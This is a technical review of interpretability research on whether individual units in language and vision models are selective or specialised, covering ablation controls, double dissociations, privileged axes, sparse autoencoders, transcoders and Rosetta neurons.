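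One of the three collections, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The models' average score fell from 82.7% to 58.7%, a loss of nearly three-quarters of their advantage over guessing. Some models could no longer write coherent text. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool", but it still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were ablated instead.

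The contrast is crude because sentences differ from non-words in grammar, in meaning, and in being made of familiar words. AlKhamissi and colleagues also cut every input to 12 tokens. A non-word usually takes several tokens, so the last token recorded was probably often a fragment from the middle of a non-word. The test could therefore easily select a unit that responds to complete words.

The researchers checked the units on new inputs, including scrambled sentences, sentences with invented content words, arithmetic and computer code. The units had a response pattern similar to that of the brain's language areas and preferred ordinary language to arithmetic and code. They also predicted recordings from people's language areas better than random units did, but only in small sets. When the sets contained 1% of the model's units, as in the main ablations, the difference was not significant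 for either collection of recordings.

### Outlier units

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) suggest in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that outlier units could explain these ablation results more simply. Language models contain a few units whose activations are up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer, and even storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a search for differences in activation tends to find such units, and that zeroing them would damage the model whether or not they had anything to do with language.

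The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t, not by the raw difference in means. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference in means and its standard error by 20, so t stays the same. An outlier unit is therefore selected only if it responds reliably more to sentences than to non-words.

Once an outlier unit is on the list, however, it could account for much of the damage. The random sets are a poor control for this because they would usually miss the outliers. If a model had ten such units, a random 1% of all units would contain none of them about 90% of the time. The results for Gemma 2B may include an exception. Ablating a random 0.5% of its units lowered its average score by less than one point, but ablating a random 1% lowered it by more than nine. The second figure is an average over three random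 sets, one of which may have included a unit essential to the model's performance.

A better control would use random units with similarly large activations. Replacing each unit's activation with its average instead of zero would also help.

### Units for grammar

A narrower contrast leaves fewer possible explanations for a unit's response. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions of them. They used BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. For each phenomenon, they ran the t-test on every unit in seven models and kept the top 1%.

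The lists were consistent. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and made a list from each half, the two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units, averaged over the models. Two random lists would share 1%. When they used only grammatical sentences and arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical, the lists also shared 1%.

To test whether the models used these units, they made the list from one half of the pairs, ablated the units, and measured accuracy on the other half. The average losses, in percentage points, were:

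| Units ablated | Loss from selected units | Loss from random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |

When 0.5% of units were zeroed, the selected units did more than five times as much damage as random ones. At 5%, most of the damage would have occurred whichever units were zeroed. One reason is that each block's output is a running total of the contributions from all the earlier layers, so zeroing a unit there erases everything they added to that coordinate. Erasing one coordinate in 20 throughout a model is likely to disrupt almost anything it does.

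Replacing activations with an average instead of zero also narrowed the gap. In five of the seven models this average was almost exactly zero, so the two methods were nearly the same. The extra damage from random units must therefore have come mainly from the other two, GPT2-XL and Gemma 3 4B, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

Losses varied widely between models. Ablating the top 1% of units lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points but DeepSeek 7B's by only 0.8, less than the average loss from ablating random units. Losses were also not significantly larger for the phenomena whose two lists agreed most closely, so a model doesn't necessarily rely on a set of units that is reliably selective.

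Both teams tested Mistral 7B on BLiMP. Ablating the 1% of units that distinguished sentences from non-words lowered its score by 21.6 points, while ablating the units that responded to a particular grammatical error lowered it by an average of 12.7. The units identified by the crude contrast therefore mattered more for grammar than those identified by the precise one. This would be expected if many of the units in the first group were important for nearly everything, though that group may also have covered many grammatical phenomena at once.

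Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the lists for different phenomena. Lists for two types of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb and between "these" and its noun, shared 15% to 23% of their units, while a list for agreement and a list for another type of phenomenon shared 6% to 8%. They conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models.

This is less certain because of another control, in which they replaced a noun or verb with a different word, kept the sentence grammatical, and listed the units that responded. These lists shared 13% of their units with the agreement lists, more than the agreement lists shared with the lists for other kinds of grammar. Some of the "agreement" units may therefore respond to an unexpected word, whether or not it breaks a rule.

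### Double dissociation

Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured each ablation only on the phenomenon they had used to choose the units. A drop in performance there is evidence that the model uses those units for that phenomenon, but not that the units are specialised for it. Testing a second task helps, but it isn't enough. If an ablation lowers grammar scores by 30 points and arithmetic scores by 5, arithmetic may be harder to disrupt, or the model may already have been close to guessing on arithmetic before the ablation.

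Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with patients who had lost one ability after brain damage and kept another. Their solution was to look for a double dissociation, which takes two sets of units and two tasks. For example, ablating two sets of units might cause these losses, in percentage points:

| | Loss on grammar | Loss on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating set A | 30 | 5 |
| Ablating set B | 4 | 20 |

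Set A matters more for grammar and set B more for arithmetic. If grammar were just the more fragile ability, it should have fallen more in both rows. Specialisation also requires the losses of 5 and 4 to be small. If they were 25 and 15, the result would still be a double dissociation, but each set would clearly serve both abilities.

The language units do not meet this standard. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand a question, so it fails any task posed in words. In people, by contrast, damage confined to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

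They tried two other localizers from neuroscience. One compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units that serve demanding reasoning. The other targets theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, by comparing ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story involve a mistaken picture of the world, so the comparison is meant to isolate reasoning about someone's beliefs.

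The results varied between models. If the arithmetic units serve demanding reasoning, ablating them should do more damage as problems get harder. AlKhamissi and colleagues report this pattern for three of ten models, including Phi-3.5 Mini. But that model's detailed scores don't seem to fit the pattern. It lost 14 points on the easiest problems and less than 5 on the hardest, where the intact model was only 7 points above guessing and so had little room to fall. Ablating theory-of-mind units had a specific effect in some models, such as Mistral 7B, but not in others.

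A larger study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more negative results. The team tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. They ablated the top 1% of units from each localizer and compared the damage with that from ablating 15 random sets of units and the least active 1%. They used three sets of theory-of-mind questions and three of mathematical or visual reasoning problems.

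Ablating the top units did not do significantly more harm than the control ablations on any of the six. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm than ablating the top ones, which Jamaa and colleagues describe as unexpected. This would be less surprising if "least active" meant lowest on the contrast, because those units would respond most strongly to easy arithmetic, and a model may well need them to solve problems.

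On all three sets of theory-of-mind questions, ablating the arithmetic units lowered scores more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did. A double dissociation requires the opposite result.

Language models may have specialised units that this localizer failed to find. Twenty stories are very few for choosing among 100,000 or more units. Even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, the top 1% would have t values above about 2.55 by chance, and the selection would be arbitrary. The same stories give a clear result in human brains, but a brain scan measures far fewer locations and averages over a great many cells at each one.

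*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used several theory-of-mind localizers on 20 models and obtained a more positive result. It compared ablating the theory-of-mind units with ablating the least active units, and also tested pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. It concludes that the theory-of-mind units were generally involved in the models' performance on pragmatics, and that the two abilities share some units. This overlap is evidence that the models use the shared units, but it counts against those units being narrowly specialised for theory of mind.

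### Encoded information and used information

A localizer can also fail by selecting a unit that distinguishes two kinds of input but doesn't affect the answer. Researchers say a network encodes information if a probe can read it from the activations. The network uses the information if changing it in the activations changes the output.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared ways of finding neurons that do one or the other. They looked for neurons that carry grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in M-BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages, which represents each word with 768 neurons per layer. Nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers gave them 156 combinations to test, because not every language has every attribute.

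They ranked the neurons in three ways:

- The linear ranking fits a linear probe and orders the neurons by the size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking fits a probe that assumes bell-curved activations, then repeatedly adds the neuron that improves its performance most.
- The difference-in-means ranking orders neurons by how far their average activations differ between labels, such as past and present. It uses no probe.

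Earlier studies had judged a ranking by the accuracy of a probe given the highest-ranked neurons, usually the same probe that had produced the ranking. This confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. To separate them, Antverg and Belinkov gave each ranking to both probes. In about half of the 156 combinations, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking in the right order. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate, partly because it was better at memorising which words had which labels.

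With the probe held fixed, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking was best for large ones. The difference-in-means ranking usually did worse than both.

To find out which neurons the model used, they changed activations and looked at the words it then predicted. Zeroing did little, because in most cases they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons without affecting the output. They had more success with shifting each neuron towards its average for the other label:

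$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,(\bar{h}_i^{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_i^{\text{old}})$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, the terms in brackets are its averages for the two labels, and $\alpha_i$ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. A shift succeeds if the model predicts the same word in the other form, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps". For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting the top 50 neurons of the difference-in-means ranking succeeded for 37% of words. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero never produced the other form and caused errors in only 1% of predictions.

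In this test, the difference-in-means ranking usually did best. It reached a success rate of 40% with 80 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish in the last layer, while the linear ranking reached 23% with 150 neurons and the Gaussian ranking 16% with 140. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear and difference-in-means rankings did best.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that their simple ranking, which uses the difference in means, is better at finding neurons the model uses but worse at finding neurons that help a probe. This is encouraging for selectivity tests because the difference in means is the numerator of a t-test.

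But the comparison favours that ranking, which picks the neurons with the largest difference in means. The size of each shift depends on this difference, so shifting the same number of neurons changes the activations more under this ranking than under the other two. A fair comparison would need the same total change for all three rankings.

The neurons were not specialised either. In the Spanish gender example, 37% of words changed gender as intended and another 12% came out wrong in other ways, so some of the 50 neurons also affected something besides gender.

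### Chinese neurons and English neurons

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited claims about language models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by gradient times activation, a form of attribution. The gradient measures how much the model's error in predicting the next token would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. Multiplying it by the activation gives a rough estimate of the effect of zeroing the neuron.

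For each language, they zeroed the highest-ranked neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting new sentences in each of the two languages. The score was the damage to the targeted language minus the damage to the other, so a positive score for the Chinese neurons means that zeroing them worsened the model's predictions more in Chinese than in English.

The Chinese neurons had a significantly positive score in all 17 models, but the English neurons had one in only five, so the full double dissociation held only in those five. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the scores were +8.8 for the Chinese neurons and −4.2 for the English ones, so ablating the "English" neurons hurt Chinese more than it hurt English.

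The sum of the two scores, called the interaction, was significantly positive in every model. It tests a weaker claim. Suppose that any ablation hurts Chinese more than English by an extra amount $f$, and that each set of neurons does an extra amount of damage $s$ to its own language. Then

$$\text{Chinese score} = s + f \qquad \text{English score} = s - f$$

and adding them gives $2s$, with $f$ cancelled out. For the Llama model, $s$ is 2.3 and $f$ is 6.5. On this reading the neurons are specialised to some degree, but the difference in fragility between the languages is much larger. The calculation assumes that $f$ is the same for both ablations, which is only a guess. A full double dissociation doesn't depend on that assumption.

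Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine models, but ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two languages and ignored the gradient, which is closer to a selectivity test. The Chinese and English neurons now each had a significant score in seven models. By these counts the asymmetry between the languages disappears, although Wu and colleagues say it reverses.

The counts also imply that at least five of the nine models showed the full double dissociation, a higher proportion than with attribution. Because the two sets of models differ, this is weak evidence that activation differences are the better guide, but it is good evidence that the result depends on how neurons are ranked. A neuron can be very active on English text without being necessary for predicting it, and another can be necessary for predicting English because it is necessary for predicting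 text in any language.

The audit found a similar dependence in neurons that respond to numbers. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted their response to the numbers 1 to 40, they found only neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily. When they allowed a curve, they found neurons in every model that responded most to a number in the middle of the range. Many of these responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", though less so in the Qwen models. A researcher who used only the first ranking could have concluded that language models have no neurons tuned to particular numbers.

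They also looked for single neurons selective for a concept such as Paris. In one representative model, the best neurons separated their concept from other text by about 6 standard deviations on the sentences used to choose them, but only about 2 on new sentences. Holding such a neuron at a high value made the model's writing worse instead of making it write about Paris. Adding a pattern of activity across many units did steer the text towards Paris.

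### Neurons chosen for their effect

The strongest evidence for specialisation in language models comes from a study that did not choose its neurons with a selectivity test. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar inputs with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron $i$ in the MLPs, they calculated

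$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times g_i$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation for each input and $g_i$ is the gradient, which here measures how strongly the model's preference between the two answers depends on the neuron. A selectivity test looks only at the difference in activation. Neuron 17 in the small image classifier passes such a test for cats, but its gradient for the cat score is zero, and so is its attribution.

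Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Lists for tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and lists for tasks in different domains by 3.0%. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they then ablated the first task's neurons and tested the model on the second. They ablated neurons by setting them to the values they would have had for the alternative input, rather than to zero. Accuracy fell by 25.9% when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different domains.

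The average of 25.9% gives heavy weight to formal reasoning, which accounts for 20 of the tasks and 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. But the pattern held in every domain:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
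| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These results have the form of a double dissociation, and the losses outside each domain are small. They differ sharply from those of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could not do any verbal task without their language units. After Han and colleagues ablated neurons for language tasks, the models made grammatical errors but could still largely reason. Han and colleagues selected neurons that affect the choice between two specific answers, so they may have missed units that the model needs to process the question at all.

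Some of the overlap within a domain is unsurprising, because its tasks share vocabulary and some are very similar. The formal reasoning tasks include the same kinds of sum written in digits and in words, and three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a noun and a word like "this". Han and colleagues report that the overlap between lists remained informative after they accounted for how similar the prompts were in meaning. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the words in the problems but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other, which suggests that the finer divisions depend on being able to do the tasks.

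Hanna and colleagues had found much less separation in five smaller models, with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. They compared circuits, which are small sets of connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. Five of their tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five tested its use, such as recalling a country's capital. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the total number of distinct connections in the two circuits. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two use tasks, and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. These results give little support to the idea of a single network for grammar.

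They then ran each circuit on the other tasks, and this time the two groups did differ. Circuits for form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use, and the reverse held for circuits for use. Two circuits can therefore share few connections and still do similar work, so low overlap isn't enough to show that two abilities are separate.

The two studies used different tasks and models of different sizes, and one compared neurons while the other compared connections. Any of these differences could explain why Han and colleagues found clearer divisions. Both studies chose components by their estimated effect on the answer, so their evidence for specialisation doesn't show that a t-test on activations would have selected the same neurons.

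## When is the single neuron the right unit of analysis?

A layer with 4,096 neurons can represent a feature along any direction in its activation space, but a selectivity test checks only 4,096 directions, one per neuron. Some parts of a network apply a separate operation to each neuron, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. Where there is no such operation, there is little reason to prefer those directions to any others. Several studies from 2026 suggest that features line up with neurons more often than many researchers had thought, especially in the later layers of language models.

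### Where a neuron's own axis is special

Modern language models are transformers, which keep a running total, called the residual stream, for each token. At each layer, the MLP multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get one number per neuron, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies the resulting activations by a second matrix. The model then adds this product, the MLP output, to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream and the MLP output each have 4,096 coordinates, while the MLP in each layer has 14,336 neurons.

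As with word embeddings, a researcher can rotate the numbers between two linear steps without changing the output, as long as the next weights undo the rotation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that applying a nonlinear function to each neuron between the steps breaks this symmetry. For example, if two neurons' totals are 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the researcher first rotates the totals 45 degrees clockwise, they become 0 and −1.41. ReLU then sets both to zero, and rotating back can't recover the 1.

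This is why MLP neurons have a privileged basis and the residual stream, in principle, does not. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates with a privileged basis. By that standard, Han and colleagues studied neurons in their work on four cognitive domains, but AlKhamissi and colleagues' "language units" were coordinates of the residual stream and therefore not neurons.

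Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that two networks must have matching neurons under some conditions. They assume that a linear map can convert one network's pre-activations (each neuron's summed input before the ReLU) into the other's, both at one layer and at the next. Each ReLU neuron bends the next layer's response where its own pre-activation crosses zero. A linear map can't remove a bend, so both networks must bend in the same places, and each neuron in one must be a rescaled copy of a neuron in the other.

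The proof covers only neurons that the network uses, which are those whose totals cross zero for some inputs and that have some weight in the next layer. Harder tasks require more such neurons and so guarantee more matches. A further theorem starts from agreement at the final layer alone, but it also assumes that the networks have no redundant neurons. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks meet that condition. The results apply to a transformer's MLPs and attention, but not to its residual stream. They also don't establish what the matching neurons respond to, which in two image classifiers could just as easily be low horizontal edges as cats.

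### The residual stream in practice

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the residual stream's coordinates are really arbitrary. They used 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in another model whose responses to a set of sentences correlated with it most strongly, and then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after rotating one model's axes at random.

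The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones. The difference is small but appeared in all 12 comparisons. The unit that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP also had a higher correlation with the label with the original axes, by 0.018 on average. Axes optimised to match the target did far better than either.

T-tests on random mixtures of a block's outputs would therefore probably find nearly as much selectivity as t-tests on the units themselves. This leaves little reason to think of language units or grammar units as natural parts of the model, though it doesn't invalidate their ablation results.

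The small advantage of the original axes seems to come from training. Across five sizes of the Pythia model, it averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significant, and 0.014 after. One possible cause, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) also mentions, is the common training algorithm Adam. It scales the update to each weight separately, so it doesn't treat all directions alike.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

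Instead of testing a layer's own axes, researchers can train a second network to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activity $\mathbf{x}$, converts it into a long list of feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, and uses the list to reconstruct the activity:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}$$

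Training brings the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping most features at zero for any one input. There are usually many more features than coordinates in $\mathbf{x}$. For example, an autoencoder eight times as wide as Llama's residual stream has 32,768 features. Each feature has its own direction, which need not match any coordinate.

A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore approximates what the MLP computes, whereas an autoencoder only represents activity at one point in the network.

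Doubts about single neurons predate these methods. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Superposition offered an explanation, and a sparse autoencoder could in principle undo it by giving each overlapping feature its own entry in the list. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), researchers switched to learned features largely because these features score better than neurons on automated tests of interpretability. In a typical test, one language model describes what activates a feature, and another tries to predict the feature's activations from the description.

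High automated interpretability scores don't show that a network learned the features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with trained weights and with random ones. In many settings, the two sets of features had similar scores. This is probably because a random network still preserves information about which words are in the text, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Comparing neurons with learned features therefore requires testing what the model uses.

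### Circuits built from neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb, "are" or "is", to the other one. From 300 pairs of sentences, they estimated each neuron's contribution to this preference. They kept the neurons that contributed most, fixed all the others at their averages, and checked how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. They also did the reverse, fixing only the chosen neurons. They repeated the procedure with other coordinates and with sparse autoencoder features.

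At the same level of performance, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The model computes the outputs by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so the outputs can't contain information that the activations lack. The activations represent that information along better axes, as the argument about privileged bases would predict. Earlier studies had compared sparse autoencoders with MLP outputs, treating the outputs as "neurons", which made neurons look much worse than they are.

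Sparse autoencoders still had a small advantage until Arora and colleagues switched to a more accurate way of estimating contributions. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, close to the number of autoencoder features needed. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

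The small size of a circuit doesn't show that its neurons are specific to verb agreement, because this experiment didn't measure what else they do. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. If 10,000 different tasks each relied on a random 200 of them, the average neuron would belong to more than four circuits.

A second experiment illustrates the difference between having a role in a task and representing a class. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large contributions, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing a single neuron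 was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These effects are impressive, but the neurons' descriptions often don't match their group names. One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Each helps the model answer this question, but naming them after the answer would misdescribe them. The team also chose the 23 neurons by hand, so the full circuit is probably less tidy than the six groups.

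For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using attribution based on pairs of sentences instead of a t-test or an ANOVA, much as Han and colleagues did, so the activations of neurons on their list will usually differ between singular and plural subjects. Many of these neurons would pass a selectivity test, but a neuron can pass such a test without being on the list. For the Dallas question, they used each neuron's activation without a comparison sentence, again without either test, so a neuron that is equally active for every question about capitals could be on the list.

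### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons among the features that transcoders learned. A transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. An MLP neuron does approximately the same when it is strongly active. (In the models they studied, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so they treated each sign as a separate neuron.) They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both of its directions closely matched those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 3 4B, the best match among 20,480 random directions would usually be below 0.1, so these matches are not due to chance.

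One study examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 5.9% of a transcoder's features in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest. Their share of all feature activations was much higher, rising from 57.9% to 82.8%, because they were active far more often than other features. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

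The share of activations that come from neuron features depends on how the transcoder is trained. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations. The claim that more than half of late-layer activations come from neuron features therefore depends partly on which transcoders were studied.

As further evidence, they tested which features are reliable by training pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and looking for features that appeared in both. In the narrowest pair, with about 32,000 features, 78% of the shared features were neuron features. In the widest pair, with about a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both transcoders, and 48% of those were neuron features.

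They also compared how the transcoder's output and the MLP's output change when the input changes slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, its neuron features alone scored about the same, and the remaining features alone scored only about 0.05. The remaining features therefore contribute little to the agreement, but a score of 0.3 also means that the transcoder matches the MLP's local behaviour poorly.

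Learned features did have advantages over single neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose a transcoder feature and a neuron, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons, even though the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988 on the same phrases. When a phrase is this rare, a neuron can have a high AUROC and still respond most strongly to other text.

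At their highest activations, neurons were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were clearly harder to interpret over their full range. Haider and colleagues assigned concepts to ranges of activation for a similar reason. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons rather than one neuron for red, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons separated the meaning better. In that case, a small group of neurons is a more useful unit than one neuron or the whole layer.

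### Selectivity in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found mixed support for the idea that larger models have enough neurons to give every feature its own, which would make single-neuron tests more useful as models grow. They studied "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. To find them in language models, they ran about 10 million tokens through two models and kept the pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match.

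The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share of the total falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Vision models showed the same pattern. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number of matches did not rise steadily with size.

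Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which a network's most important features each have their own neuron and the rest are in superposition. If the importance of the $r$th feature is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, the number of features with their own neuron grows as $N^{1/\beta}$ in a network of $N$ neurons. The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ of about 1.4 to 2.

Their theory also predicts that Rosetta neurons should become more selective in larger models while other neurons stay polysemantic. The results fit this prediction, but neither of their main measures is class selectivity as a t-test would measure it. For language models, they measured how strongly a neuron's output weights favour a few words over the rest of the vocabulary, using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values stand out. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) report in *Disentangling MLP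 Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that neurons with a single coherent meaning have high kurtosis. But kurtosis here measures which words a neuron makes the model more likely to write, and a neuron that always promotes the same few words could respond to many kinds of text.

For vision models, GPT-5.4 was asked whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared one visual feature. Like precision in the top 60, this test leaves out nearly all of the neuron's activity.

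One Rosetta neuron in Pythia 6.9B, which responds to JavaScript, meets a strict standard for detection. Dravid and colleagues used it to rank computer functions written in several programming languages, then kept the highest-ranked functions up to 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98, so the selection contained nearly all the JavaScript and little else. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but was not a Rosetta neuron scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection.

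The first neuron's hits easily outnumber both its misses and its false alarms, which doesn't seem true of any unit that Gale and colleagues described in AlexNet. The comparison favors the neuron in one respect, because its score for a function could draw on many tokens. The neuron was also a chosen example, and the experiment didn't test whether Pythia uses it to write JavaScript.

### Why features might get their own neurons

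*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studied how specialised neurons arise in networks with one hidden layer. Each input was a list of 60 numbers and belonged to one of 25 separate clusters. In each cluster, the correct output depended on a different one of the 60 numbers. The network was not given the cluster labels, so it had to learn both the clusters and their rules.

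They measured specialisation from the weights. For cluster $c$, let $\mu_c$ be the direction of its centre and $v_c$ the direction that determines its output. For a neuron with weights $w$, the score is

$$S_c = \frac{\sqrt{\langle w, \mu_c\rangle^2 + \langle w, v_c\rangle^2}}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the neuron reads only those two directions. The team called a neuron specialised if it scored at least 0.9 for some cluster. They then measured its responses, and counted how many specialised neurons had more than half of their total squared activation on inputs from their own cluster. The results varied widely with the activation function:

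| Activation function | Specialised, as a share of active neurons | Responding mostly to their own cluster, as a share of specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% |

As a baseline, Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the orientations of the neurons' weights, and effectively none reached 0.9. Training had therefore aligned the neurons with particular clusters. But with GELU, fewer than half of the specialised neurons responded mostly to their own cluster, so a neuron's weights can be aligned with one cluster while the neuron is still active for many others. With ReLU, only about one active neuron in ten met both criteria. The clusters were also well separated and each had its own rule, which favours specialisation. Classes such as cats and dogs share many features, so a network is less likely to develop separate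 neurons for them.

Neuroscientists have a related argument for studying the tuning of single cells. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) point out in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a cell's firing rate can't be negative and that firing uses energy. Suppose two cells represent two independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each cell represents one variable, it has to add 1 to stay nonnegative, and the pair's total squared activity averages 2.67. If the cells represent 45-degree mixtures instead, each has to add 1.41, and the average rises to 4.67. Giving each variable its own cell therefore uses less energy. But if the two variables are never extreme at the same time, mixtures can use less.

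Whittington and Dorrell argue that when such constraints shape the responses of single neurons, those responses can show which method a network uses. Their example is a version of the XOR problem with a third input that separates the two classes by a gap. If the gap is wide, a network learns to rely on the third input and represents the four input combinations with two neurons. If the gap is narrow, the network uses four neurons, one for each combination. Single-neuron responses show this difference clearly only if the researcher groups inputs by combination. A t-test that grouped them by class would find selective neurons in both networks.

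Evidence from brains also suggests that axes matter. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes come much closer to the best possible match in vision networks and perceptual brain areas than in language models. Selectivity tests on individual units may therefore be better justified in image models than in a language model's residual stream.

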